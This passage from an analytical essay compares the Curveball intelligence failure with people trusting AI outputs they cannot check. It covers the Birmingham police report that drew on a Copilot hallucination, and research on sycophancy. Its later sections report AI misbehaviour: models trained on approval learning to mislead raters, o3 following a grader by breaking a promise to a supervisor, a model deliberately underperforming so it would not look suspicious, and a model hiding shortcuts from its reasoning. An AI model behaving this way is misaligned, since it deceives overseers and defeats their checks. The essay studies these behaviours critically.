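The broad belief left open what form the programme took. Iraq might have had germ trucks, but it might also have hidden work in civilian factories, or kept only the knowledge to start again later. Suppose an analyst was 80 percent sure that Iraq had an active biological programme, and thought there was an even chance that such a programme would use trucks. Before hearing Curveball's story, she would have put the probability of trucks at 40 percent. Suppose she then made two generous assumptions, that he had a 50 percent chance of being reliable and that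 a fabricator had a 50 percent chance of mentioning trucks. His story should have raised her estimate to 67 percent. If she gave him a 10 percent chance of being reliable and assumed that a fabricator would certainly have mentioned trucks, her estimate should have risen only to 43 percent. These inputs are guesses, but an analyst would have needed to trust Curveball a great deal to reach "high confidence".

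Jervis writes that without Curveball, the agencies would almost certainly have said that Iraq was seeking the ability to make biological weapons, but could have said little about the size of the programme or whether any stockpiles existed. That would have been closer to the truth. Iraq's past behaviour was therefore not enough to support the judgment that it had biological weapons. The agencies relied on Curveball's claims to go further, so better analysis would have changed their conclusion about biological weapons as well as their degree of certainty.

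The comparison with scientific laws also makes the analysts' reasoning look stronger than it was. A physicist who throws out an odd result is relying on a law that many people have tested independently. Nobody had confirmed the theory about trucks that led the analysts to set aside the wall at Djerf al-Nadaf, and much of their confidence in it came from Curveball, whose account the wall contradicted.

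Jervis points out that other countries' intelligence services reached the same general conclusion as the Americans, although they had different information. Their agreement is good evidence that people could believe Iraq had weapons without American political pressure. It is much weaker evidence about the mobile plants, because the services that judged Curveball's story were relying on the same informant.

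The analysts also gave too little weight to missing evidence, as Jervis acknowledges. They did not ask what else they should see if the trucks were real, such as the safety measures a mobile germ plant would need. The CIA had contacted Iraqi scientists around the world, and the October estimate did not discuss how little they had reported. If an analyst initially put the probability that the trucks existed at 0.8, and thought each search had a 30 percent chance of finding them if they did, one failed search should have lowered her estimate to 0.74, and three to 0.58, provided that the searches did not all miss for the same reason. The trucks would still have been more likely than not to exist, but the probability would have been too low to justify high confidence.

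The WMD Commission told President Bush that the agencies had failed to make clear how much of their analysis rested on assumptions instead of good evidence. Jervis calls a similar failure the central analytical error, and adds that the analysts did not fully understand their own thinking. If they had written that they believed in the trucks mainly because Iraq had cheated before, a reader could have asked what the new reports added.

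He is right that the truth was strange, but that does little to excuse the analysts' trust in Curveball. They would have had to understand a secretive dictator who was working against his own interests to predict that Iraq had no weapons, but they needed only to consider that an asylum seeker might lie to get a visa to doubt Curveball.

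## When people rely on AI outputs they cannot check

In October 2025 West Midlands Police, the force that covers Birmingham, wrote a report on the risks of admitting supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv to a match there. The report mentioned a match between Maccabi and West Ham United on November 9, 2023, that never took place. The force had got this false information from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and senior officers approved the report without noticing the error.

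Analysts trusted Curveball's reports partly because they were detailed and matched what the analysts expected. An AI model can give detailed answers on almost any subject in seconds, and readers usually know as little about how it reached them as the CIA knew about the BND's interviews. The Birmingham case had far smaller consequences than Curveball's, but two official inquiries have reconstructed it in enough detail to separate the AI's errors from the officers'.

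### The ban on Maccabi's supporters

Aston Villa were due to host Maccabi in Birmingham on November 6, 2025. For risky matches, the city council can convene a safety advisory group, in which police, officials and others discuss precautions. The police first planned for Maccabi's supporters to attend, but changed their minds after holding a video call with Dutch commanders on October 1 and reading official Dutch reports. The call and the reports concerned Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier, which had led to serious disorder. On October 16, the advisory group told Aston Villa to give Maccabi's supporters no tickets.

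The false match cannot have caused that advice, because it appeared eight days later, in a written report that the police presented to the group on October 24. Cooke (2026), then the chief inspector of constabulary, set out the sequence for the Home Secretary in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, after his team had collected about 200 documents and held 20 interviews. One interviewee said the match came from a Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination", the usual term for a falsehood that a model presents as fact.

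Copilot may still have contributed to the ban through other claims. On October 9 the group's chair asked the police for a clearer reason for excluding the supporters. A commander wrote back the next day that in Amsterdam "people were thrown into the river" and the disorder had targeted Muslim communities. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by members of Parliament, some of the questionable information in his letter came from an AI search. The officers who briefed the group on October 16 did not repeat the letter's false claims, but Cooke thought the commanders would have had those claims in mind when they recommended the ban.

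The police preferred a ban before they sent the letter. On October 8 the commander recommended that the group review whether away supporters should attend, and the national football policing unit told the Home Office that it expected a ban. The AI-derived claims therefore probably strengthened a view that the officers already held. However, neither inquiry gave the date of the Copilot search, so an officer could have run it before October 8.

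The IOPC, the watchdog that investigates police conduct in England and Wales, has described the October 24 report as the document that "underpinned the decision to ban Maccabi fans". This can only be true of the group's second decision, which kept the ban in place. The chair had promised "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue" after public criticism of the first decision.

### What the police report got wrong

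Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the October 24 report. The table gives six of them.

| Claim in the police report | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | There was no such match |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders said they had deployed 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris |
| Maccabi supporters threw members of the public into the river | Members of a pro-Palestinian group had apparently thrown one Maccabi supporter into a canal |
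| 500 to 600 supporters targeted Muslim communities | Supporters had targeted individuals, not residential communities |
| Supporters seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | Official Dutch reports mentioned one alleged assault on one driver |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer had lost some hearing |

The AI did not produce all of these errors. Chief Constable Craig Guildford later called the figure of 5,000 officers a "professional assumption", and the force's own notes of the call with the Dutch gave about 2,000. The Home Affairs Committee wrote only that the false claims about the supporters' behaviour were "partly AI-generated". Readers of the report could not tell which errors came from a person and which from Copilot.

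Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force's assessment, and the committee agreed. The errors support that conclusion. Apart from the false match, Cooke listed seven inaccuracies, and all of them made the disorder look worse or Maccabi's supporters look more dangerous. If careless mistakes were equally likely to exaggerate and to understate the trouble, the chance that all seven would exaggerate it would be 1 in 128. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because one mistaken belief can produce several errors and Cooke chose which ones to list, but carelessness alone is still a poor explanation.

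The claim about the river resembles the story of the wall at Djerf al-Nadaf because the police already had evidence against it. Officers had reviewed the official Dutch reports, which described a Maccabi supporter in the water. WINPAC's analysts at least noticed the wall, though they made up a reason to ignore it, whereas the police seem not to have compared their claim with the reports at all.

The force's usual vetting should have caught this, but its intelligence staff had not vetted some of the contents of the October 24 report, and the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in writing it. The force consulted only the Dutch police about Maccabi, although the club had played more recently in other countries. It did not consult Birmingham's Jewish community until after it had recommended the ban. Like the CIA's collectors, who had lists of questions that presumed Iraq had weapons,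 the officers gathered information mostly from sources likely to tell them about danger from one side.

None of this proves that a ban was wrong. In September the force had received high-confidence intelligence that some local people were talking of arming themselves before the match, which was a reason to fear for the visitors' safety. But the police told the public mainly about the visitors' own behaviour. Cooke found no evidence that antisemitism or political interference had influenced individual officers, though the committee could not rule out political pressure on the decision.

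### How the source disappeared

On December 1, 2025, Guildford told the committee that the false match came from "social media scraping" and denied that it came from AI. On January 6 he said it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. He corrected this a few days later and apologised. The committee accepted that he had believed what he said. It had seen evidence that Copilot was used without authorisation and that those involved had not at first told him.

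Mohammad Harith's report stayed in circulation without the warning that he was a fabricator. Copilot's answer lost its label as AI output even sooner, when an employee copied it into a police document. It then looked like the rest of the document, and a reader who would have been wary of an AI's answer had no reason to be wary of one that appeared to come from a police commander.

Senior officers then repeated Copilot's inaccurate information to the advisory group and in Parliament. One officer told inspectors that the force had based its media messages on the October 24 report. A journalist who heard a claim about Amsterdam in an interview and later in Parliament might have thought the second statement supported the first.

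In August 2026 the IOPC announced that it was investigating Guildford, who had by then retired, as well as three officers and a member of staff. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC has not decided whether anyone has a case to answer. In its final report in September, the inspectorate asked chief constables to introduce thorough quality checks on intelligence work that uses AI, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). West Midlands Police has stopped using AI for this work.

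Anyone could have checked the false match against a list of fixtures in a minute or two, without access to a secret site or a hostile country. The committee said the officers had failed to do "even basic due diligence". If people miss errors this easy to find, they will presumably miss more when checking takes a specialist several days or is impossible.

### Experiments on AI advice that agrees with its user

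In *'Just like I thought'* (2023), Friso Selten, Marcel Robeer and Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen describe an experiment with Dutch police officers that is similar to the Birmingham case. They showed the officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. Some recommendations matched the officers' intuitive judgment and others did not, and only some came with an explanation. Officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their judgment, and the explanations had no effect on trust.

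Officers who reject advice that conflicts with their judgment will catch some of the system's mistakes. But if they follow the system only when it agrees with them, it can hardly correct their own mistakes, and they may become more confident because a computer seems to have reached the same conclusion independently.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) compared advice from algorithms with advice from human experts in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. In a study of 904 people in the Netherlands, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about a group, with no significant difference between advice from an algorithm and advice from an expert. The effect did not appear when the researchers repeated the study with 1,345 civil servants. They suggested that civil servants had become more alert after a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities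 relied on a discriminatory algorithm to look for childcare benefits fraud. People therefore seem to be selective about advice from humans as well as machines, and they may be less selective after a public failure.

The systems in these experiments gave fixed advice, whereas a chatbot can adapt its answers to the person using it. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Steve Rathje and colleagues had 3,285 people discuss political topics with chatbots, some of which agreed with them and some of which challenged them. Short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain. Participants also considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. They judged the source by whether they liked its conclusions, much as a WINPAC analyst could come to trust Curveball because his story made sense.

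The agreeable chatbots would have said the same thing whether or not it was true, like the fabricator in the probability model who always mentions trucks, so their agreement gave participants no evidence about the topic.

Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths (2026) studied how such agreement affects learning in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. Their 557 participants tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers with help from an AI. Someone who sees only examples that fit her current guess will become more confident in it without getting closer to the rule. A chatbot with no special instructions hindered participants about as much as one told to be sycophantic. When the examples came at random from the true rule, participants discovered it about five times as often.

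People in all these experiments knew they were dealing with a computer, and most of the tasks were short. Birmingham's advisory group did not know it was reading an AI's claims, and an analyst who uses the same assistant every day for a year may learn to distrust it or may stop checking its claims. The experiments are better evidence that agreement makes AI advice more persuasive than of how large the effect is in the workplace.

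### Why training can reward agreement

Curveball learned from his interviewers' questions what interested them, and he had a flat and an income to protect. Training can similarly lead an AI model to give people the answers they want to hear.

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They then commonly ask people to choose the better of two answers, train a second model to predict these choices, and adjust the first model so that its answers score higher. The method works well when people can recognise a good answer, but when they can't, a false answer that looks right scores as high as a true one, and an answer that agrees with the rater may score higher.

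Gentzkow and Shapiro described a similar problem for news outlets, whose customers take agreement with their own views as a sign of quality. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that both people and the models trained to predict their preferences sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested what happens when raters have too little time to check answers. They trained models on human approval and gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer. The training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. After training, people accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and 18 for computer programs. Nobody had told the models to deceive anyone,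 but answers that persuaded hurried raters earned more reward.

In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the updated model flattered users and endorsed doubtful ideas. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

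In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating somebody. Developers have since replaced those models, so the figure may no longer hold. But sycophancy may persist, because participants rated the sycophantic answers as better, had more trust in the models that gave them, and were more willing to use those models again. A company that removes sycophancy may therefore lose some of its customers' goodwill.

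Sycophancy may have had nothing to do with the invented match in the Birmingham case. Neither Cooke nor the committee gave the wording of the Copilot search, so we cannot tell whether the question encouraged the answer. A model can also invent a match in reply to a neutral question, because a plausible opponent and date are easy to generate. An informant who invents things usually has a motive that a careful interviewer can look for, but there may be no such motive behind a hallucination.

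### Models that follow the grader

Much recent training of AI models relies on an automated grader, which scores the model's work. A model that does what its developers intend will behave identically to one that does whatever the grader rewards, as long as the grader rewards the right things. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell the two apart.

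Researchers from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. In the first set, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. The second set reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A model that follows the grader should break the promise after training on the first set and keep it after training on the second, while a model that follows OpenAI's leaders should do the opposite.

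They tried this on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in training, before any safety training. A late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9 percent when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

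The late version broke the promise about as often before reading any documents as after reading the first set, so the documents about finishing the task changed little. The model behaved strikingly well once it had reason to expect a reward for honesty, and an inspector who saw only that behaviour would have thought it trustworthy.

The researchers also tested 14 sets of coding tasks with preferences that hardly matter, such as two equivalent ways of writing a loop. As training continued, o3 increasingly chose the grader's preference over those of users and developers. Its choices changed comparatively little when the invented conflict was between other parties, which makes it less likely that the later versions had merely become better at absorbing documents. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage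 points.

The o3 versions came from the middle of a training run that focused on capabilities, so they are not the model OpenAI released. The trend was also stronger on some tasks than on others. Højmark and colleagues stress that a model may reason about graders in programming tasks that look like its training but not in ordinary conversation. Still, the experiment makes it much harder to dismiss the possibility that a model behaves well because it expects somebody to reward it.

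In these tests, a reward-seeking model often gave the answer the grader favoured over the one the user favoured, so such a model doesn't necessarily flatter its user. The user benefits if the grader can recognise the truth and rewards it. The danger is greatest on questions that the grader can't check either, because there the model has learned only what looks correct.

Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's published assessment of its Claude Mythos model, in which a model got a task's correct answers without permission and then submitted a deliberately worse solution. It had reasoned that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A BND analyst had mistakenly found Curveball more believable because he did not claim to know everything. There is no evidence that Curveball left gaps in his story on purpose, but the model did make its solution worse to avoid suspicion,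 so modest imperfection is poor evidence that an AI is honest.

### A penalty that hid shortcuts

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it. The CIA had nothing similar for Curveball and could not even get transcripts of his interviews. But the written reasoning is useful only as long as it continues to reflect what the model does.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed 61 percent fewer shortcuts, so someone who read only its reasoning would have thought the penalty was working well. However, the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

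Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. It was one accident in one company's training, so it cannot show how often the same thing would happen elsewhere. But nobody designed the run to produce this result, which makes it more convincing than a demonstration researchers set up to find hidden shortcuts.

Managers can have the same effect on people. WINPAC's analysts could see how their managers treated Jerry after he exposed Curveball. An office that punishes people for reporting errors will soon receive fewer reports, even if its staff make just as many errors.

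Højmark and colleagues found another gap between reasoning and behaviour. In tests of two o3 versions, the models wrote about the grader in 30 to 32 percent of cases but took the action it favoured in 39 to 42 percent. Some of those actions may have had other causes, but an overseer who looked only for written mentions of the grader would probably have missed some cases where it influenced the action.

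### Where the comparison with Curveball holds

AI safety researchers do not seem to have used Curveball as an example. Højmark and colleagues introduce their subject with a game-playing program that learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin, and a pneumonia-detection program that learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray. Both programs produced right answers for the wrong reasons, as a reward-seeking model does. Curveball's story adds the people receiving the answer, who wanted one, had an idea of what it would be, and relaxed when they heard it.

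The comparison with Curveball is most useful for cases where people can check only part of an AI's output. The true details in Curveball's story made analysts more willing to believe the part about mobile weapons plants, which they could not check. Similarly, a lawyer may check the parts of an AI's answer that she knows about, find them correct, and trust the rest. How far that trust is justified depends on whether the model is as reliable on the rest as on the parts she checked.

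A model's high scores on problems with known answers are good evidence that it can solve such problems, but weaker evidence about how well it answers questions that nobody could grade in training. Developers can reward correct answers directly in mathematics or programming, where a computer can test them. For a judgment about a foreign government's intentions, they have to rely on what a person or another model finds convincing.

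People who use AI may also leave the checking to others, as Defense HUMINT did in its role as a "conduit". An employee who pastes an AI's answer into a document may assume that the senior officer who signs it will check the facts, and the officer may assume that the employee already has. The Home Affairs Committee found that Birmingham's advisory group, the last body that could have caught the errors, did not challenge the police either, although the events in Amsterdam were on the public record.

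### Where it fails

A model's user can do things that nobody could do with Curveball. She can get answers to follow-up questions at any hour, and she can ask for the source of a claim and open it to see whether it supports the answer. She can also start a new conversation and ask again without revealing what she expects, whereas Curveball remembered what his interviewers had already let slip.

Repeating a question is therefore more informative with a model than it was with Curveball. A model ordinarily has no record of its earlier answers in a new conversation, so an invented detail may change, as with the faulty instruments in Bovens and Hartmann's analysis.

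But some errors come back every time. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets the same 80 right on every attempt. Of its 20 wrong answers, 10 change from one attempt to the next and 10 are always the same. A user who asks every question five times and keeps only the consistent answers will have 90 left, of which 10 are wrong. This lowers her error rate from 20 percent to 11 percent, but even asking a hundred times would not lower it further.

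Developers and researchers can test a model much more thoroughly than users can. They can ask it thousands of questions whose answers they already know, far more than any informant could have answered. They can also change what a model has learned about its grader and compare the two copies, as Højmark and colleagues did. Comparing Curveball's statements before and after he heard the Zirndorf rumour about the BND's office would have been a poor substitute, because other things in his life had also changed.

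Such tests are less conclusive if the model can recognise them. Højmark and colleagues did not simply tell models what the grader wanted, because a capable model might treat this as a test and give the answer it expected the evaluator to approve of. In one of the examples they found, OpenAI's gpt-5.5 treated a conflict between a grader's and a user's preferences as a test and submitted code in the style the user preferred. Curveball also knew that his interviewers were assessing him, but they could not retrain him to see what changed, as researchers can with a model.

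An AI model is also a worse source than Curveball was because millions of people can use the same model at once. If two intelligence agencies ask it the same question, they may receive the same false answer, compare notes and each take the other's report as confirmation. The Americans and the Germans reassured each other about Curveball in much the same way, but over years of exchanges between governments. With a shared model, this could happen in an afternoon without anyone knowing that the two reports had a common source.

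Checking a model's answer with a different company's model helps less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. A second model's agreement is still some evidence, but it should count for less than that of a witness who learned about the matter in some other way.

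The second difference is how easily detail can be produced. Curveball needed his training as an engineer to satisfy the BND's experts. A language model can produce an engineer's vocabulary, a list of suppliers or a table of temperatures without access to any factory. The police report gave an opponent, competition, stage and exact date for the false match. That much precision from a human witness would at least suggest that he had looked something up.

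## What can be done when a source cannot be checked

The CIA could not question Curveball about the wall at Djerf al-Nadaf without meeting him, but it could still admit how little it knew about him and work out how much of its case depended on him. Several safeguards like these work without access to the informant. They can stop people from trusting him more than the evidence allows, though they cannot establish whether he is lying.

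### Separate grades for the source and the statement

NATO still uses a code that the British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed during the Second World War. It grades every report with a letter for the source and a number for the statement.

| Letter | The source is | Number | The statement is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
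| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Impossible to judge | 6 | Impossible to judge |

An honest official who passes on an unlikely rumour might get A5. A new informant gets F, because the letter depends on a source's record and he has none.

Curveball should have been rated F (reliability cannot be judged) in January 2000, with perhaps a 3 (possibly true) for his story. His next hundred reports should not have changed the F, because nobody had checked whether they were true. The October 2002 estimate described him only as "credible". If it had used "F3" instead, a member of Congress could have seen that the agencies had never been able to judge his reliability.

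However, people find it hard to judge the two grades separately. Baker, McKendry and Mace found in 1968 that people who assigned the codes mostly chose matching pairs, such as A1, B2 and C3. Some matching is reasonable, because reliable people tell the truth more often. But if the grades nearly always match, the second one adds little, and a reader cannot tell which of the two the grader thought about.

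Miron, Patten and Halpin suggested in 1978 that graders infer the quality of a statement from the quality of its source. Curveball's analysts did the reverse, judging him reliable because his story was plausible. The separate letter grade for the source would have been most useful against this mistake, provided that they had not simply chosen a B for him to match a 2 for his story.

Readers also interpret the codes inconsistently. Samet (1975) gave American army captains reports with different grades and asked which of two camps was more likely to be attacked. In a separate task, the captains assigned a probability to each grade. In about a third of cases, a captain's two answers conflicted or the comparison between them was inconclusive.

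In a more recent experiment, 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts rated the codes without seeing a report. They thought a confirmed statement from an unreliable source (E1) was slightly more likely to be accurate than an improbable statement from a completely reliable one (A5), which is sensible because the confirmation comes from somebody else. But when asked how trustworthy the information was, they rated A5 higher. Only 62 percent of the analysts said they knew the scales, and 175 members of the public gave broadly similar answers, so training does not seem to have helped the analysts much.

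Grading alone would not have exposed Curveball, because an officer can assign a grade without checking the source's claims. The Defense HUMINT Service, which thought a plausible report validated its source, might have raised him to B within months. The code would have worked only with a rule that a source stayed at F until some of his reports had been independently confirmed. The estimate would then have had to justify "high confidence" in a judgment that depended mainly on a source graded F.

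### What American agencies must now write about their sources

A 2004 law put a director of national intelligence above all the American intelligence agencies, and the director's office, ODNI, writes rules that apply to them all. The Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues Directives on History, Sourcing, Priorities* quotes the first directive on sourcing, from October 2007, which required "consistent and structured sourcing information" for all significant reporting on which a judgment or a level of confidence depends.

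The current versions of the two main directives date from January 2015, according to a list published by Secrecy News. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206) works together with the general standards for analysts in ODNI's *ICD 203*. Under those standards, analysts should identify the sources behind a judgment and describe what affects the sources' quality and credibility. They should also identify critical gaps in their information and work with collectors to fill them.

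Under these rules, the October 2002 estimate would have had to describe the four informants instead of just citing "multiple sources", and a reader might have noticed that most of the reports came from a man no American agency had vetted. If the rule about gaps had led analysts to list the lack of access to Curveball as a critical gap in 2000, the CIA would have had a reason to press the BND two years before it did.

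But the directives mostly govern what analysts write, and WINPAC's analysts believed Curveball. They could have described him as a chemical engineer with direct access, and said that other informants supported his detailed reports. A sceptical reader would still have had to ask how they knew he had that access. Following the rules would probably have shown how thin the evidence was, but not that Curveball was lying.

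A recall notice, which attaches a warning to a fabricator's original reports, helps only after an agency has identified the fabricator. Defense HUMINT had begun using such notices by 2005. The practice would have kept Mohammad Harith's report out of the estimate, but it could not have kept Curveball's out, because no agency declared him a fabricator until May 2004. Notices also work better when every assessment lists the reports it used, because an officer who withdraws a report can then find the conclusions that depended on it and warn the people who read them.

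### Judging the man before hearing his story

Physicists have a similar problem with results they expect. A team will search for mistakes when a measurement looks wrong, and may stop searching as soon as it looks right. In a blind analysis, a computer adds a secret number to the result or hides part of the data, and the team reveals the answer only after choosing its methods and looking for errors. The team therefore cannot check more carefully because it dislikes the result.

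An intelligence agency could have one officer judge an informant's credibility from the facts about him, before hearing his story. In Curveball's case, she would have learned that he was an asylum seeker who had first claimed to be an embezzler, then offered more valuable information, and became less cooperative once he had asylum. She would have asked for his university and employment records, then written down how far she trusted him before anyone told her that his story matched what UN inspectors had suspected for years.

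The order matters because an analyst's trust in the informant largely determines how much his report should change her estimate. An analyst might think there is a 40 percent chance that Iraq has germ trucks, and an even chance that a fabricator would mention them. If she gives the informant a 20 percent chance of being reliable, his report should raise her estimate to 50 percent. If she gives him 80 percent, it should rise to 86 percent. An analyst who decides how far to trust him after hearing a story she likes can drift from one figure to the other without noticing.

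The evidence for this safeguard is indirect. Koehler's scientists and the Stanford students in the death penalty experiment rated research methods more highly when they agreed with the results, which they could not have done without knowing the results. But they were judging studies, and an informant is harder to separate from his story because whether he had access depends on what he claims to have had access to. An officer could have asked whether Curveball still worked at the design centre in 1997 without hearing his claims about germs, but she could have learned even from the "ball" in his codename that he was a source on weapons.

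In a blind assessment in 2000, the officer would most likely have said that she could not judge Curveball, because no American agency had his records. That answer would have been correct and useful. Analysts would have found it harder to call him credible if it had been on file before they began to admire his technical detail.

### Questions with known answers

An interviewer can test an informant by mixing in questions she already knows the answer to. Choosing the right questions matters more than asking many of them. Suppose an honest witness answers 95 percent of questions correctly. A fabricator who once worked at the same place will do equally well when asked to name his colleagues, so ten correct names are no reason to trust him more. But he might have only a 50 percent chance of correctly answering a question about something that only people on the secret project would have learned.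 If the interviewer initially thinks an informant is as likely to be honest as not, one wrong answer to such a question should lower her estimate that he is honest to 9 percent.

The BND's experts asked Curveball about pumps, which any chemical engineer could have discussed. His description of the doors at Djerf al-Nadaf was a much better test, though an unplanned one, because American agencies already had satellite images that showed the answer. He got it wrong, and the analysts then explained away the images. A test with a known answer therefore works only if the people running it decide beforehand what they will conclude from a wrong answer.

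This safeguard was the most likely to expose the lie itself, and it did not require meeting Curveball. When the BND let the CIA send written questions in the autumn of 2002, the CIA could have asked him to mark the trucks' route on a site plan that showed the wall. He might have invented an explanation, but he had none when an officer showed him the images in 2004.

Developers test AI models this way on a large scale. If a model answers 300 test questions without a mistake, its developers can be about 95 percent confident that it errs less than 1 percent of the time. With only ten correct answers, they could be equally confident only that it errs less than about 26 percent of the time. Both figures assume that later questions will resemble the test questions and that the model does not behave differently during tests. Known-answer tests are good at catching ignorance and careless invention,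 but much worse at catching selective dishonesty. An informant who lies only about things nobody can check will pass any number of them, and so will a model that answers dishonestly only when it can tell that nobody is evaluating it.

### Taking one source away

Analysts can also ask how much weaker their conclusion would be without a particular source. This takes an afternoon and requires nobody's permission. A State Department analyst acknowledged after the war that without Curveball, the agencies could have said only that Iraq wanted a mobile programme and was looking for components. If they had said this in the October 2002 estimate, Congress would have known that the unqualified statement about biological weapons depended on one man.

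The test can falsely reassure analysts who count the remaining sources carelessly. Suppose two analysts each start with a 40 percent probability that the trucks exist. In the table, the careless analyst treats all four informants as independent witnesses and triples the odds for each. The careful analyst also triples the odds for Curveball, but she multiplies them by only 1.5 for the second asylum seeker and 1.2 for the man who described fermenters, and she gives Harith no weight.

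| | With all four informants | Without Curveball |
|---|---|---|
| Careless analyst | 98 percent | 95 percent |
| Careful analyst | 78 percent | 55 percent |

The careless analyst would conclude that Curveball hardly mattered, because she gave the other three sources too much weight. Taking one source away cannot correct that mistake.

Analysts also need to remove any conclusions that relied on the source. The agencies were confident that Iraq had chemical weapons partly because they were confident it had biological ones, and the foreign services that endorsed Curveball had read the same reports. An analyst who deleted only his hundred reports would still have had a file full of judgments they had influenced. A colleague who had never read the reports could do better by writing a new assessment from the remaining material.

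This test would have shown the CIA which informant to investigate first, though not that Curveball was lying. An agency that cannot investigate every informant can start with the one whose removal changes its conclusions most. That is often better than starting with whoever says something surprising, and it would have put Curveball first from 2000 onwards. Of all these safeguards, this test seems to offer the greatest benefit for the least effort.

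### When a claim can be checked without its author

In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an AI model it had not released. Outsiders knew less about this model than the CIA knew about Curveball, but for many of the results this did not matter. About 45 percent of the papers came with code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof step by step, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean. A proof's validity does not depend on who wrote it, so a reader who runs the check does not need to judge the source's reliability.

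Less than a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three had Lean code. The withdrawal was a model of how to recall a report, because OpenAI traced the error into the dependent papers and withdrew them together. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company had published the results with procedures for revising papers, after consulting an independent group of advisers at the Institute for Advanced Study.

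Readers of a machine-checked proof still have to check that the computer has proved the theorem they care about. The Xena blog gives a short piece of code that looks like a statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. But the code also allows zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. An expert would notice this quickly, but in harder cases checking the statement can mean reading thousands of lines of definitions. For a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem, about 5,600 lines of definitions are crucial. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the part on the sporadic groups.

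About 38 of the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper's main theorem is Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is only a corollary from the same paper. A reader told only that the paper came with a checked proof could easily assume the proof covered the main result, much as readers of the October 2002 estimate could take "credible" as a judgment on Curveball himself. But a mathematician is in a much better position than those readers were, because the code is public and she can read what it proves.

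Some claims about the past can also be checked in this way. Anthropic announced in October 2026, in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, that its model Claude had worked out the origin of the "seed" numbers behind widely used American cryptography standards. The National Security Agency had supplied the seeds without explanation, and some people suspected a hidden weakness. Earlier searchers had followed an agency employee's recollection that the seeds came from a joke phrase. Claude found that they came from an ordinary random number generator that took its starting value from the clock. Filippo Valsorda, who had announced a bounty for the answer, reproduced the result.

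Anyone can run the generator and check whether it produces the same numbers, and a wrong explanation would almost certainly produce different ones. Intelligence officers usually hope for a source like the employee, who had inside access and a plausible memory. Claude had no inside access, but people could confirm its answer without having to trust it.

### Judgments that no computer can check

Most of what governments want to know is harder to check. A forecast can be compared with what happens, but only later, and one result is weak evidence of how good the forecaster is. Suppose a forecaster is right either 90 percent of the time or 60 percent of the time, and we consider both equally likely. One correct forecast raises the probability that she is the better kind from 50 to 60 percent, while ten in a row raise it to 98 percent. Counting correct forecasts is a good way to judge a weather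 forecaster, who makes a new prediction every day, but somebody who predicts whether a dictator will start a war may never make ten comparable predictions.

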